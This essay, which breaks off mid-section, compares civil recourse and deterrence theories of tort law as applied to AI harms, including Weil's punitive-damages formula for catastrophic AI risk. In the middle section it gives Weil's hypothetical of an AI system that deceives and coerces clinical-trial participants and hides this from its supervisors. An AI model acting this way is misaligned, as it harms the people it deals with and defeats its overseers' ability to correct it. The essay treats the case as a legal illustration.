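# Goldberg and Zipursky's civil recourse theory of tort law and harms caused by AI

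## Goldberg and Zipursky's account of tort law

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, sue whoever committed it. In a typical case, a driver looks down at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian sues for negligence, which means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. If she proves her case, the court orders the driver to pay her damages.

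If the facts were slightly different, the other main kinds of liability would apply. If the driver was delivering parcels for a company, the company is also liable for the driver's tort, however carefully it hired and trained its staff. This is called vicarious liability. If the driver was paying attention but the car's brakes were defective, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer under products liability, the law on injuries from defective products. And if rock from a demolition crew's blasting had hit her instead, the crew would probably have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable care. This is called strict liability.

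Scholars disagree about what these suits are for. Many American law professors see tort law as a policy tool: courts make careless drivers pay to encourage other drivers to take more care, or to shift the cost of accidents to people who can bear it. John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham think the suit is about what this driver did to this pedestrian. In their civil recourse theory, tort law defines injurious wrongs and gives victims the power to seek redress from those who wronged them. The disagreement matters for harms caused by AI because an AI system can injure someone without any person having obviously wronged the victim.

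The idea goes back to Zipursky's *Rights, Wrongs, and Recourse in the Law of Torts* (1998), where he gave the name "substantive standing" to the rule that a plaintiff may sue only over a violation of her own right. Goldberg's *The Constitutional Status of Tort Law* (2005) drew on John Locke and William Blackstone for the claim that citizens have a right to a law for the redress of wrongs. The two also wrote more than two dozen papers together, in which they often complained that nearly everyone in the field, whether they cared about justice, efficiency or compensation, took tort law to be a way of allocating losses, when its subject was wrongs. They set out the full theory in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020).

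### The four features of a tort

Oberdiek (2020), in a review also titled *Recognizing Wrongs*, sets out the four features by which the book defines a tort. First, an authoritative legal source, such as a line of court decisions or a statute, must have recognized the conduct as a wrong. Standing up a friend for dinner, for example, is shabby, but no court treats it as a tort.

The conduct must also have injured someone or been a failure to prevent an injury. Suppose two drivers holding phones run the same red light, and only one hits a pedestrian. Only that driver has committed a tort, though both were equally careless. Philosophers call this moral luck, and such cases seem awkward for a theory of wrongs. Goldberg and Zipursky answer that the tort duty is narrower than the moral one. Morality may forbid exposing other people to unreasonable risks at all, while the duty in tort law is not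 to injure them by doing so. The driver who hit no one has not breached that duty.

A tort is also a relational wrong. It breaches a duty owed to a particular person or class of persons, and so wrongs them and not merely the public. The victim can sue for that wrong. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a prosecutor may charge the driver whatever the pedestrian wants, but the tort claim belongs to the pedestrian or her representative.

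The relational feature is the most important to the theory, and its classic illustration is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. A man tried to jump onto a departing train. A railroad employee carelessly jostled him, and he dropped a package that turned out to contain explosives. The blast knocked down some heavy scales at the other end of the station, and they fell on Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case because, in the legal philosopher Jed Lewinsohn's summary of Judge Benjamin Cardozo's reasoning, she was not among the people the employee's conduct foreseeably endangered, so he had breached no duty to her. She had to show "the violation of her own right", and carelessness toward the man with the package was not enough. Goldberg and Zipursky call this the proper-plaintiff principle, under which only the person whose own right was violated may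 sue for a tort.

Almost any legal system would have rejected Mrs. Palsgraf's claim. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, points out that German and Italian courts also refuse negligence claims for utterly unforeseeable injuries. Cardozo rejected hers on the more basic ground that the railroad had not wronged her, and courts in most American states now follow him. Ramakrishnan thinks this ground is mistaken. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a builder searches the records so thoroughly that it becomes extremely improbable that anyone but Alma owns the building next door. The builder carelessly destroys it, and it then emerges that Bessie was a co-owner. Surely he must compensate Bessie too, although nobody could have foreseen her existence.

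Defenders of Cardozo can reply that the builder owed care to the building's owners, whoever they were. Ramakrishnan finds this strained, but it seems to fit how people think about such duties; a driver owes care to whoever is at the crossing. His second example is harder to answer. A factory owner pollutes a neighboring plot. He is negligent toward other residents, but he has excellent, though misleading, evidence that the plot's owner has agreed to the damage. He has not been careless toward that owner, however the owner is described, yet it seems clear that he must pay. The established doctrine of transferred intent has the same structure. If a gunman shoots at one person and kills another whose presence he could not have known about, courts hold him liable for battery to the second, by the fiction that his intent "transferred" to that person.

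Ramakrishnan concludes that torts are pigeonholes for sorting the cases in which someone is morally responsible for infringing another's right against injury, whether or not he mistreated that person. Goldberg and Zipursky are somewhat better placed to answer him than other admirers of *Palsgraf*, because a person can breach a duty of noninjury without being disrespectful or even blameworthy. But this answer leaves them with a thin notion of "wrong", not very far from what Ramakrishnan would put in its place. His argument gives little support to the policy-minded view, however, because like them he thinks that the core of tort law tracks ordinary morality between persons.

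### Where there is a right there is a remedy

An old legal maxim underlies the four features, *ubi jus ibi remedium* ("where there is a right, there is a remedy"). Goldberg and Zipursky restate it as the principle of civil recourse, which holds that the victim of a legal wrong is entitled to an avenue of recourse against the person who wronged her. The fuller wording reproduced in *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* (2021) covers both enlisting the state's help to enforce a right and making demands after someone has violated it. According to a survey cited in Geistfeld's *Tort Law and Civil Recourse* (2021), forty American state constitutions expressly or implicitly guarantee access to the courts for a remedy for injury.

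Many scholars have nonetheless dismissed the maxim as empty, for a reason that goes back to the judge and legal theorist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. Holmes warned lawyers against confusing law with morality, and proposed understanding a legal duty in terms of the sanction for breaching it. On this reading, "drivers have a duty not to run people down" means only that a court will make them pay if they do. If having a right likewise means only being able to get a remedy, then "where there is a right there is a remedy" just means "where there is a remedy there is a remedy".

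Goldberg and Zipursky avoid the circularity by adopting the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of duty. For Hart, a person has a legal duty not to do something when a valid rule of the legal system forbids it. A rule's validity depends on its standing within the system and does not require that the rule be morally justified. A legal duty is therefore distinct from a moral duty, and it is also more than a price for certain conduct. On Hart's account, a driver who runs people down breaks a rule each time, even if he promptly pays each of them, whereas on Holmes's account the payments leave nothing to hold against him. Once duties and rights exist apart from remedies, the principle that the state ought to give a right of action to anyone whose right has been violated becomes a substantive claim that someone could deny.

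Their other target was William Prosser, the most influential American torts scholar of the twentieth century. Prosser treated a tort as harm to the plaintiff paired with socially undesirable conduct by the defendant, so that a single suit could compensate for the harm and deter the conduct. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this doesn't explain why the law contains the particular torts it does or how judges reason about them. In *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2021) describe Prosser's heirs, rather than the economists, as the main opponents of their book. Those heirs hold that judges in hard cases simply weigh deterrence, compensation and whatever else seems relevant, which Goldberg and Zipursky regard as by far the most common view among torts scholars.

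Goldberg and Zipursky use a social-contract argument to explain why the state owes victims a way to seek redress. They take the argument from Locke but leave aside his theory of natural rights. A state claims authority over its members and asks them to settle their quarrels without force. People would have no reason to accept that authority if it left them unable to defend themselves or to hold to account those who wrong them. The state must therefore define wrongs, appoint fair officials to judge them, and let victims bring their claims. Goldberg and Zipursky compare this entitlement to the right to vote. It is a right to a procedure, so the pedestrian may still lose her case. In *Replies to Commentators*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2022) also use the principle to fault American law for failing to provide adequate accountability when police officers use excessive force against people of color.

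### The contrast with corrective justice

Civil recourse theory grew out of corrective justice theory, an older rival to the economic view. Jules Coleman and Ernest Weinrib developed corrective justice theory in the 1980s. Its central claim is that a wrongdoer owes the victim a duty to repair the loss the wrong caused. Goldberg and Zipursky agree with Coleman and Weinrib that a tort suit links two particular people and that judges should attend to what happened between them, but they disagree about what happens after the injury.

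On the corrective justice view, the driver acquires a duty to compensate the pedestrian at the moment he breaks her leg, and the court's job is to enforce it. Goldberg and Zipursky deny that any such duty arises automatically. They rely on the early twentieth-century legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished rights, which correspond to other people's duties, from powers, which are abilities to change other people's legal position. The driver's carelessness violated the pedestrian's right, and this gives her a power to summon him before a court to answer for what he did. The driver has a corresponding liability, which in Hohfeld's sense means that he is exposed to her use of that power. If she sues and proves her case, the court can order him to pay. If she chooses not to sue, he owes her no legal debt.

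This also changes how we understand remedies. Courts issue injunctions, which order a defendant to stop doing something, and award punitive damages, which go beyond the amount of the loss. Both are easy to understand as ways of responding to a wrongdoer but hard to understand as repair. A duty to repair fits compensatory damages better, but still not exactly. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, courts award what is "fair and reasonable", which need not make the victim whole. Torts are too varied for a single measure of wholeness, and no sum of money undoes a shattered leg. Goldberg and Zipursky also reject the idea that paying damages is the next-best way for the driver to do what he should have done in the first place. His duty was to avoid hitting her, and paying her two years later is a poor substitute for that. They think the payment makes more sense as a way of holding him accountable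 for his failure.

Weinrib (2011) took up the dispute from the corrective justice side in *Civil Recourse and Corrective Justice*, part of a Florida State University symposium on the new theory. The answer that fits his general position is that the pedestrian's right to bodily safety survives the injury, and so does the driver's duty, which becomes a duty to make good the damage. A bare power to sue would then leave out the most important thing, the reason the court should order payment to her. Others in the corrective justice camp were more conciliatory and suggested that tort law might simply be the system of recourse through which people press claims of corrective justice. Goldberg and Zipursky (2011) rejected this compromise in *Civil Recourse Revisited* and continued to defend their theory as a competitor.

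The continuity view seems at least as natural for ordinary road accidents. Most people would think that a decent driver ought to offer to pay without waiting to be sued. But this may be a moral duty and not yet a legal one, and Goldberg and Zipursky deny only the legal duty. Their account has a clearer advantage in explaining punitive damages and the plaintiff's control over whether a claim goes ahead. Many cases will come out the same way on either theory, since both require that the defendant wronged the plaintiff.

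### Where the wrongs come from

So far the theory explains why victims of wrongs may sue, but not which ways of injuring people are wrongs. The most serious criticisms are about the second question.

Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, argues that the principle of civil recourse is compatible with almost any rule of liability. Many state constitutions guarantee a remedy for injury to one's person or property. Strict liability for every injury would satisfy a literal reading of these guarantees, but no state court has held that its constitution requires such a rule. So a court cannot determine from the principle alone whether a driver should pay for all the harm he causes or only for harm he causes carelessly. The court needs some other basis for deciding, and in Geistfeld's view that basis gives tort law its purpose.

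Goldberg and Zipursky try to fill the gap by defining a tort as a way of mistreating someone that the law forbids. Geistfeld thinks the notion of mistreatment belongs to an earlier age, when people had no central government to protect them and had to defend their honor to discourage further attacks, so an injury by another person was an affront. In his view, modern accident law is concerned with preventing physical harm and compensating for it, and mistreatment has a role only in the highly culpable cases that attract punitive damages. The objection has some force in the case of the pedestrian. Courts hold drivers to the standard of a reasonable person, even those too clumsy to meet it, and "mistreatment" is an odd word for what a clumsy driver does when he is trying his best. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that this is odd, but say that failing to meet an unforgiving standard can still be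 a wrong. They concede that a few strict liability rules probably fall outside their account.

Oberdiek is much more sympathetic to the theory, but he worries that it leaves tort duties unjustified. He thinks the social-contract argument probably justifies the victim's right of recourse, but he finds no comparable defense of the duties whose breach triggers that right, such as the duty to drive carefully or not to defame. Hart's account shows only that a legal system contains these duties and that people treat them as binding, which can be true of bad rules too. Oberdiek also sees an inconsistency. If it is enough that the duties are a settled and accepted part of the law, the same should have been enough for the right of recourse, and the appeal to Locke was unnecessary. But if the right of recourse needed a further argument, the duties need one as well.

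*On Tort Law's Dualisms* (Calabresi and Smith, 2022) reports that a third critic, Catherine Sharkey, who favors an economic account, made the related charge that the theory has no convincing explanation of what a civil wrong is. *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory* replies that judges do not need a philosophical theory of wrongs, but do need to know which wrongs the law already contains and how to develop them responsibly. Courts began with familiar and uncontroversial wrongs, and litigants have since pressed them to extend the list. When judges extend it, they rely on community norms and on a sense of what courts are competent to handle. Goldberg and Zipursky call the result a "constructed and curated gallery of wrongs" and the method dual constructivism.

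Goldberg and Zipursky have tried to show that their method can decide a hard case. A therapist uses a controversial technique for recovering memories, and her patient comes to believe that her father abused her as a child. The police investigate and find too little evidence, but by then the father's life has been badly damaged, and he sues the therapist for negligence. The harm was foreseeable and the therapist could have avoided it, so a judge who looked only at those facts might well rule for him. Goldberg and Zipursky direct the judge to the existing law on therapists, which has long recognized a duty of loyalty to the patient, and to how courts treat other third-party claims against professionals. A duty to protect the father's feelings would conflict with that loyalty. They conclude that the therapist should ordinarily win, and most state appellate courts that have faced the question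 agree that she owes the father no duty.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the theory gives judges no guidance, at least where there is related law to reason from. It is a weaker answer to Oberdiek's objection. Goldberg and Zipursky cite with approval the modern courts that came to treat sexual harassment at work as a distinct legal wrong. Feminist lawyers had to persuade those courts that conduct many workplaces had long tolerated was wrong, and they probably could not have done so by pointing to settled norms alone.

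## Deterrence theory and its proposals for AI liability

Deterrence theory, the law-and-economics view, holds that courts should set liability so that people take the precautions that are worth their cost. The aim is to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, which can mean accepting some accidents. For example, a country could prevent almost every road death by banning cars, but hardly anyone thinks that would be worth it.

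### Care and activity

Judge Learned Hand gave the standard test for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A person is careless if he omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent times the size of that harm. Suppose an AI developer can spend $8 million on a safeguard that removes a 10% chance of a $100 million loss to outsiders. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $10 million. If nobody could sue, a developer interested only in profit would skip it. Under negligence, the developer would face $10 million in expected damages for skipping it, so it would buy the safeguard. Strict liability has the same effect, because the developer would pay for any harm, and the safeguard costs less than the expected damages.

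If the safeguard cost $12 million, the developer would not buy it under either rule, but the loss would fall on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. Who bears the loss matters to a deterrence theorist mainly because it affects how much of an activity people carry out. Suppose the $8 million safeguard leaves a 5% chance of the same loss, a risk no affordable precaution could remove, and the developer would earn $3 million from releasing the system. Under negligence it would release the system, since it has taken reasonable care and the remaining expected loss of $5 million falls on others. Under strict liability it would bear that loss itself and so would hold the system back. If the $3 million is the whole benefit of the release, strict liability gives the better result.

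Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses driving to make the same point in *Your AI Breaks It?* When a driver hits someone, courts ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether he needed such a large SUV.

The economic case for liability is especially strong where whoever creates the risk knows much more about it than the government does. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that a regulator who writes safety rules has to know which steps make a system safe, and that even the leading developers do not fully know this. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its system causes has a reason to use everything its engineers know, to look for better methods, and to wait six months if current ones aren't good enough.

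### Weil's proposal

Weil (2024) develops this reasoning into a detailed proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review). He starts from the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. He argues that training and deploying the most advanced AI systems belong in this category, so developers would be strictly liable for the resulting harm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he concedes that judges will probably find it strange to class any kind of software development with dynamite.

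Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doubts that strict liability is needed for this purpose, because releasing a system that nobody knows how to make safe can be careless. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts rarely question a person's decision to drive because social norms permit ordinary driving, but no such norm permits releasing a dangerous AI system. This argument seems right for flagrant cases. Weil's argument is stronger where the remaining risk is small enough for a jury to think the release reasonable, but still larger than the benefit.

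Strict liability would not be enough to deter the largest risks. A developer can pay only what its assets and insurance cover, so harm beyond the point of bankruptcy costs it nothing more, and no one could sue after human extinction. Weil told AXRP that existing insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion.

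Weil's solution is to make developers pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. A system that will do this might have done something much worse in another setting, and the developer could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. Weil would have the jury estimate the catastrophic risk the developer took and award punitive damages for it.

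He gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if measures that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this figure over all payable injuries.

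Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deploying the system carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion loss, so N is $100 million. Suppose one deployment in ten leads to an accident like the clinical trial, which harms a hundred participants by $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The expected payable harm, CT, is then $1 million. Each participant's harm is a tenth of CT, so if the last fraction is 1, each receives a tenth of N, or $10 million, in punitive damages. Together they receive $1 billion. The developer pays this in one deployment out of ten, so it pays $100 million per deployment on average, which equals the expected loss from the risk it created.

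The calculation works only if CT is the harm expected before deployment. Weil defines it this way, but in the same piece he also treats it as the harm the system has actually done, which here would be $10 million. The punitive damages would then be only $100 million per accident, and the developer would pay an average of $10 million for a $100 million risk. His own example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) has a similar problem. The trial system carries a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion, and each of the hundred participants receives $20 million. Weil does not adjust for the chance that no accident would have happened and the developer would have paid nothing.

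The first reading fits his purpose better and gives developers less reason to prevent only small accidents while leaving the underlying danger unchanged. A developer that halved the number of accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk would face $2 billion in punitive damages for each remaining accident.

This approach depends on having enough warning accidents. In the example, there are a thousand for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, each would have to lead to damages of $100 billion, far more than insurers cover. Weil accepts that liability works badly when warning accidents are this rare, which is one reason he would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. Harvard Law School's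 notice for a 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists this insurance as part of his framework, alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

### More cautious economic conclusions

Other scholars who use economic analysis want much smaller changes. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, works out which liability rules would maximize social benefit and concludes that AI mostly resembles traditional products. He finds difficulties with very complex and opaque systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders, but he thinks courts can deal with them by refining existing law. For example, it can be hard to prove that a developer's mistake caused an injury, but courts have found ways to handle a similar problem in medical malpractice cases, where the patient might not have recovered even with proper care. Herbosch also suggests treating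 inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which manufacturers are already strictly liable.

Herbosch and Weil disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Herbosch limits his analysis to existing and foreseeable AI, which he says can perform specific tasks but lacks general intelligence. That description already fits poorly with the general-purpose models that Ramakrishnan discusses, which write software, do research and deal with customers. Herbosch's conclusion may well be right for a diagnostic tool or a spam filter, but that would not show that ordinary tort law can handle a trillion-dollar risk.

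His point about benefits to outsiders applies to Weil's systems too. In the earlier example, suppose the release would also bring $4 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The total benefit is now $7 million, more than the $5 million expected loss, but under strict liability the developer still holds the system back. Ramakrishnan considers this a major reason to prefer negligence, under which a jury can take such benefits into account. Weil answers that governments should pay for these benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits, instead of letting developers impose risks for free. That would be better if governments could identify the benefits accurately, which seems doubtful for a technology with so many uses.

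In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that strict liability should depend on what risk remains after reasonable care and on who can reduce or insure against it. He would not hold an AI financial adviser liable whenever its clients' investments fell, because the adviser can't control the market and no insurer can spread a loss that hits everyone at once.

Ramakrishnan also points out that strict liability can work worse than negligence when a developer might go bankrupt. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release could save the company if it persuaded a jury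 that it had been careful. Weil's punitive damages are meant to restore the incentive by making the developer pay five times as much for the riskier release. But with one warning accident per ten deployments, even the safer release would require damages of $100 billion per accident, so the developer might be unable to pay for these smaller accidents too.

### Why the victim collects

Goldberg and Zipursky object that deterrence theory does not explain why victims, and almost no one else, may sue. If the purpose of a suit is to make dangerous conduct expensive, it should not matter much who brings it. A witness with a dashcam recording might be a better enforcer than an injured pedestrian who remembers nothing, but the witness has no claim. Mrs. Palsgraf lost because the railroad had not wronged her, even though a judgment for her would have encouraged railroads to be careful.

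Economists usually reply that victims are efficient enforcers because they know about the accident and have a strong motive to sue. That is a good reason to let victims sue, but it does not explain why courts reject suits by everyone else, or why judges spend so much effort deciding whether the defendant breached a duty to the particular plaintiff.

Weil's proposal is unusually vulnerable to the objection. In the invented example, each trial participant collects $100,000 for her own injury and $10 million for a risk imposed on strangers. The $10 million does not measure anything the developer did to her, and a fine or a tax could give the developer the same incentive. Weil prefers liability to a tax because the risk a particular system adds is hard to measure, whereas an accident gives the jury new evidence. This is a reason to wait for an accident before charging the developer, but not to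 give the money to the victim, since a government agency could use the same evidence to set a fine. Weil has also considered sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which suggests that, for his purposes, it doesn't much matter who receives them.

Zipursky defends a different kind of punitive damages from Weil's. He argued in *A Theory of Punitive Damages* (2005) that the victim of a willful or malicious wrong may be entitled to more than compensation, because the way the defendant treated her justifies a punitive response. This explains why courts usually require malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement because a careful developer can also create an uninsurable risk, and he argues that the requirement fits badly with the aim of deterrence.

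The U.S. Supreme Court has also restricted punitive damages for harm to people other than the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), an Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged it to think of the state's other smokers. The Court ruled by five votes to four that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the case, and may consider such harm only in judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct toward the plaintiff was. The majority added that potential harm can help justify an award, but only if the plaintiff was the one who might have suffered it.

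Weil's formula bases the award almost entirely on potential harm to others, so the decision is a serious obstacle. A defender could try to distinguish it by arguing that the Court worried Philip Morris could not answer the claims of absent smokers, some of whom might have known the risks, while an AI developer could fully contest the estimate of catastrophic risk. But Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from risks that never materialized. Courts are also wary of punitive awards that are many times the compensatory damages, and in the invented example the ratio is 100 to 1.

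### Tort law's public purposes

In *Torts as Public Wrongs* (2011), Michael Rustad of Suffolk University argued that civil recourse theory reduces tort law to private disputes and neglects its public purposes, such as punishing and deterring corporate misconduct. Lawsuits do serve the public in this way. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private suits have helped to bring about car recalls. He also describes the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The suit made public an allegation that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. But injured people or their families brought these suits over their own injuries. The suits are evidence that recourse for private wrongs can protect the public, which Goldberg and Zipursky can accept, but not that plaintiffs should collect damages for risks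 to everyone else.

Weil's defenders could reply more simply that a theory of what tort law is does not prevent a legislature from using tort law for something else. If Congress or a state let injured plaintiffs collect for catastrophic risks in order to make AI safer, civil recourse theorists could say that it had attached a regulatory scheme to tort law, but they would need another argument to show that the scheme was a bad idea. Weil says that his case for liability is not a case for judge-made law. He thinks legislation is the more likely route to his punitive damages, and he has worked on strict liability bills in Rhode Island and New York. The civil recourse objection therefore has much more force against a judge who adopted his formula without a statute than against a legislature that enacted it.

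The lack of other regulation strengthens Weil's argument. Ramakrishnan calls current American oversight of these models "anemic and haphazard", although California and New York now require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols. He thinks preventing a biological catastrophe may matter far more than justice between plaintiff and defendant. This is a persuasive reason to want something like Weil's incentives until better rules exist. It is less clear that courts should supply them, especially if a legislature willing to pass his scheme could impose fines or require licenses instead.

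### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan also raises the problem that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own systems and disclosing what they find. Deterrence theorists have to take this seriously whatever the purpose of tort law is. Bad test results hurt sales, and in a lawsuit they can help a plaintiff show that the system caused the injury and that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A record of thorough testing can also help the defense. But AI developers, unlike makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods, mostly do not face regulators who can demand tests and disclosure.

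Strict liability would solve only part of this. The plaintiff would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of what the developer knew would still tend to increase the award, and evidence about causation would become more damaging to the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it. If a criminal then uses the model for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model he used. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, they might be able to prove it from the company's logs. Publishing the weights is thus the riskier choice, but it makes the company safer in court. Under strict liability, the company would not have to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, as it must under negligence.

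Weil's formula could make the problem worse because it depends on estimates of catastrophic risk, which he hopes tests of the models will supply. In the invented example, an internal test that raised the estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the punitive damages for each accident from $1 billion to $10 billion. He partly addresses this by having the jury count what the developer reasonably should have known as well as what it knew, but a jury would find it hard to say what a test that nobody ran would have shown. An insurer might also insist on tests before offering cover. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough on its own, and that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to make sure developers investigate these risks before anyone is hurt.

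## Defective AI products and self-driving cars

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian even though its manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. A deterrence theorist may still want the manufacturer to pay. Goldberg and Zipursky would find liability harder to justify, because they base it on a wrong to the victim, and it is not obvious that a careful manufacturer has wronged her.

Part of Goldberg and Zipursky's answer is that failing to meet an unforgiving standard can still be a wrong, as they also say of clumsy drivers. They make the same point about battery, libel and nuisance in *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability* (Goldberg and Zipursky 2016). It applies to trespass too. A homeowner who relies on a surveyor's honest mistake and builds a shed a foot over the boundary has trespassed on his neighbor's land, however careful he was.

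Blasting is different, because a careful demolition crew has not fallen short of any standard. Goldberg and Zipursky wrote in 2010 that liability for such abnormally dangerous activities "does not fit" their account. In 2016 they still conceded that it can be liability without wrongdoing, but they offered the rationale that people may impose known and substantial risks on others provided they pay for any injuries. They regard this as a very narrow exception. Gregory Keating replied in the Fordham Law Review that other strict liability torts also do not match their template of wrongful conduct. If he is right, the exception is wider than they admit. Weil's proposal to class advanced AI with blasting would also widen it, and a developer could then owe damages to people it had not wronged.

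### Three kinds of defect

Goldberg and Zipursky do not put products liability in this exception. American courts developed modern products liability in the 1960s. It holds sellers responsible for dangerous defects, to some degree regardless of how the defects arose. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) think the usual label, "strict", is misleading, because the seller is liable only if the product was substandard. Courts recognize three ways a product can be substandard, and the paper gives an example of each.

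A product can have a manufacturing defect, a design defect or a warning defect. A product with a manufacturing defect differs from what its maker intended. For example, a child bites into a tuna sandwich and a small nail from the can injures her throat. A design defect is present in every unit of a model. A woman unfolds a lawn chair, for instance, and the sharp mechanism that every chair of that model has under the armrest cuts off her finger. A product has a warning defect when its maker fails to warn adequately of a risk. Suppose a man takes a new pain medicine as prescribed and has a heart attack. The manufacturer knew of studies showing a fourfold increase in risk, and told its sales force to assure doctors that the studies were no cause for concern.

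The maker's care matters much more in design and warning cases than in manufacturing defect cases. To decide whether a design is defective, most courts ask whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost, and they judge warnings by what a reasonable maker would have disclosed. Many scholars therefore think that design and warning claims are really negligence claims. But a cannery that sells a can of food with a nail in it is liable for the resulting injury even if its inspections were as good as anyone's.

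Goldberg and Zipursky say the cannery has wronged the child. It had a responsibility not to injure people by selling dangerously defective food, and it let a bad can onto the market. This thin notion of a wrong seems more natural here than with the clumsy driver, perhaps because the cannery sold the food as safe to eat. Goldberg and Zipursky don't extend the notion to every injury a product causes, and they say it is reasonable to doubt the case for liability where there is "not even a whiff of manufacturer fault".

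This limit matters for AI because one copy of a program rarely has a flaw that the other copies lack. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a flaw in the software looks like a design defect, and a company that designed carefully has a good defense. Herbosch suggests that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would remove that defense.

### Whether products liability is worth its cost

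*The Easy Case* was a reply to *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, in which the economic analysts of law Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2010) concluded that the case for products liability is weak for a wide range of products. They argued that companies already lose sales when their products hurt customers, and regulators already set safety rules, so the threat of lawsuits may add little. Many victims also have insurance. Legal costs are about as large as the compensation victims receive, and Polinsky and Shavell compare the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

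Goldberg and Zipursky answered that the evidence on safety was too thin to support such a conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell relied on a handful of studies, chiefly of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and earlier reviewers of the same literature had drawn no conclusion either way. Markets can also react too late, as when defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths before the recall. On compensation, Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a man who loses $100,000, gets $30,000 from his insurer and settles for $60,000. Out of the settlement, his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer $10,000. The remaining $30,000 is much less than he lost, but it may matter a great deal to him.

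Goldberg and Zipursky's main objection was that Polinsky and Shavell had left accountability out of their comparison. Customers can stop buying a dangerous lawn chair and a regulator can fine its maker, but neither makes the company answer to a woman who lost a finger in the chair.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that Goldberg and Zipursky had called the case easy without discussing the costs. Their complaint about costs is fair. They also questioned the appeal to justice. They argued that perhaps only employees, not firms, can be morally responsible, in which case justice would require penalizing the culpable employees. They added that a firm's liability insurer may pay the damages, and the victim's own insurer may collect them.

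These doubts seem less serious. Insurers also pay for most of the harm careless drivers cause, and few people conclude from this that careless drivers don't wrong anyone. Goldberg and Zipursky also rely on Hart's notion of a legal duty, and a company can break a legal rule whether or not it is a moral agent.

The skeptical argument is much weaker for a pedestrian than for a customer. Polinsky and Shavell were more favorable to claims by bystanders, because a company does not lose customers by injuring strangers. A person hit by a driverless taxi is usually a stranger to the company that runs it.

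### Tilley's theory of delegated care

Cristina Carmody Tilley, a law professor at the University of Iowa, shares Goldberg and Zipursky's view that tort law is about relations between particular people. In *Just Strict Liability* (2022), she tries to find a wrong where they concede there is none.

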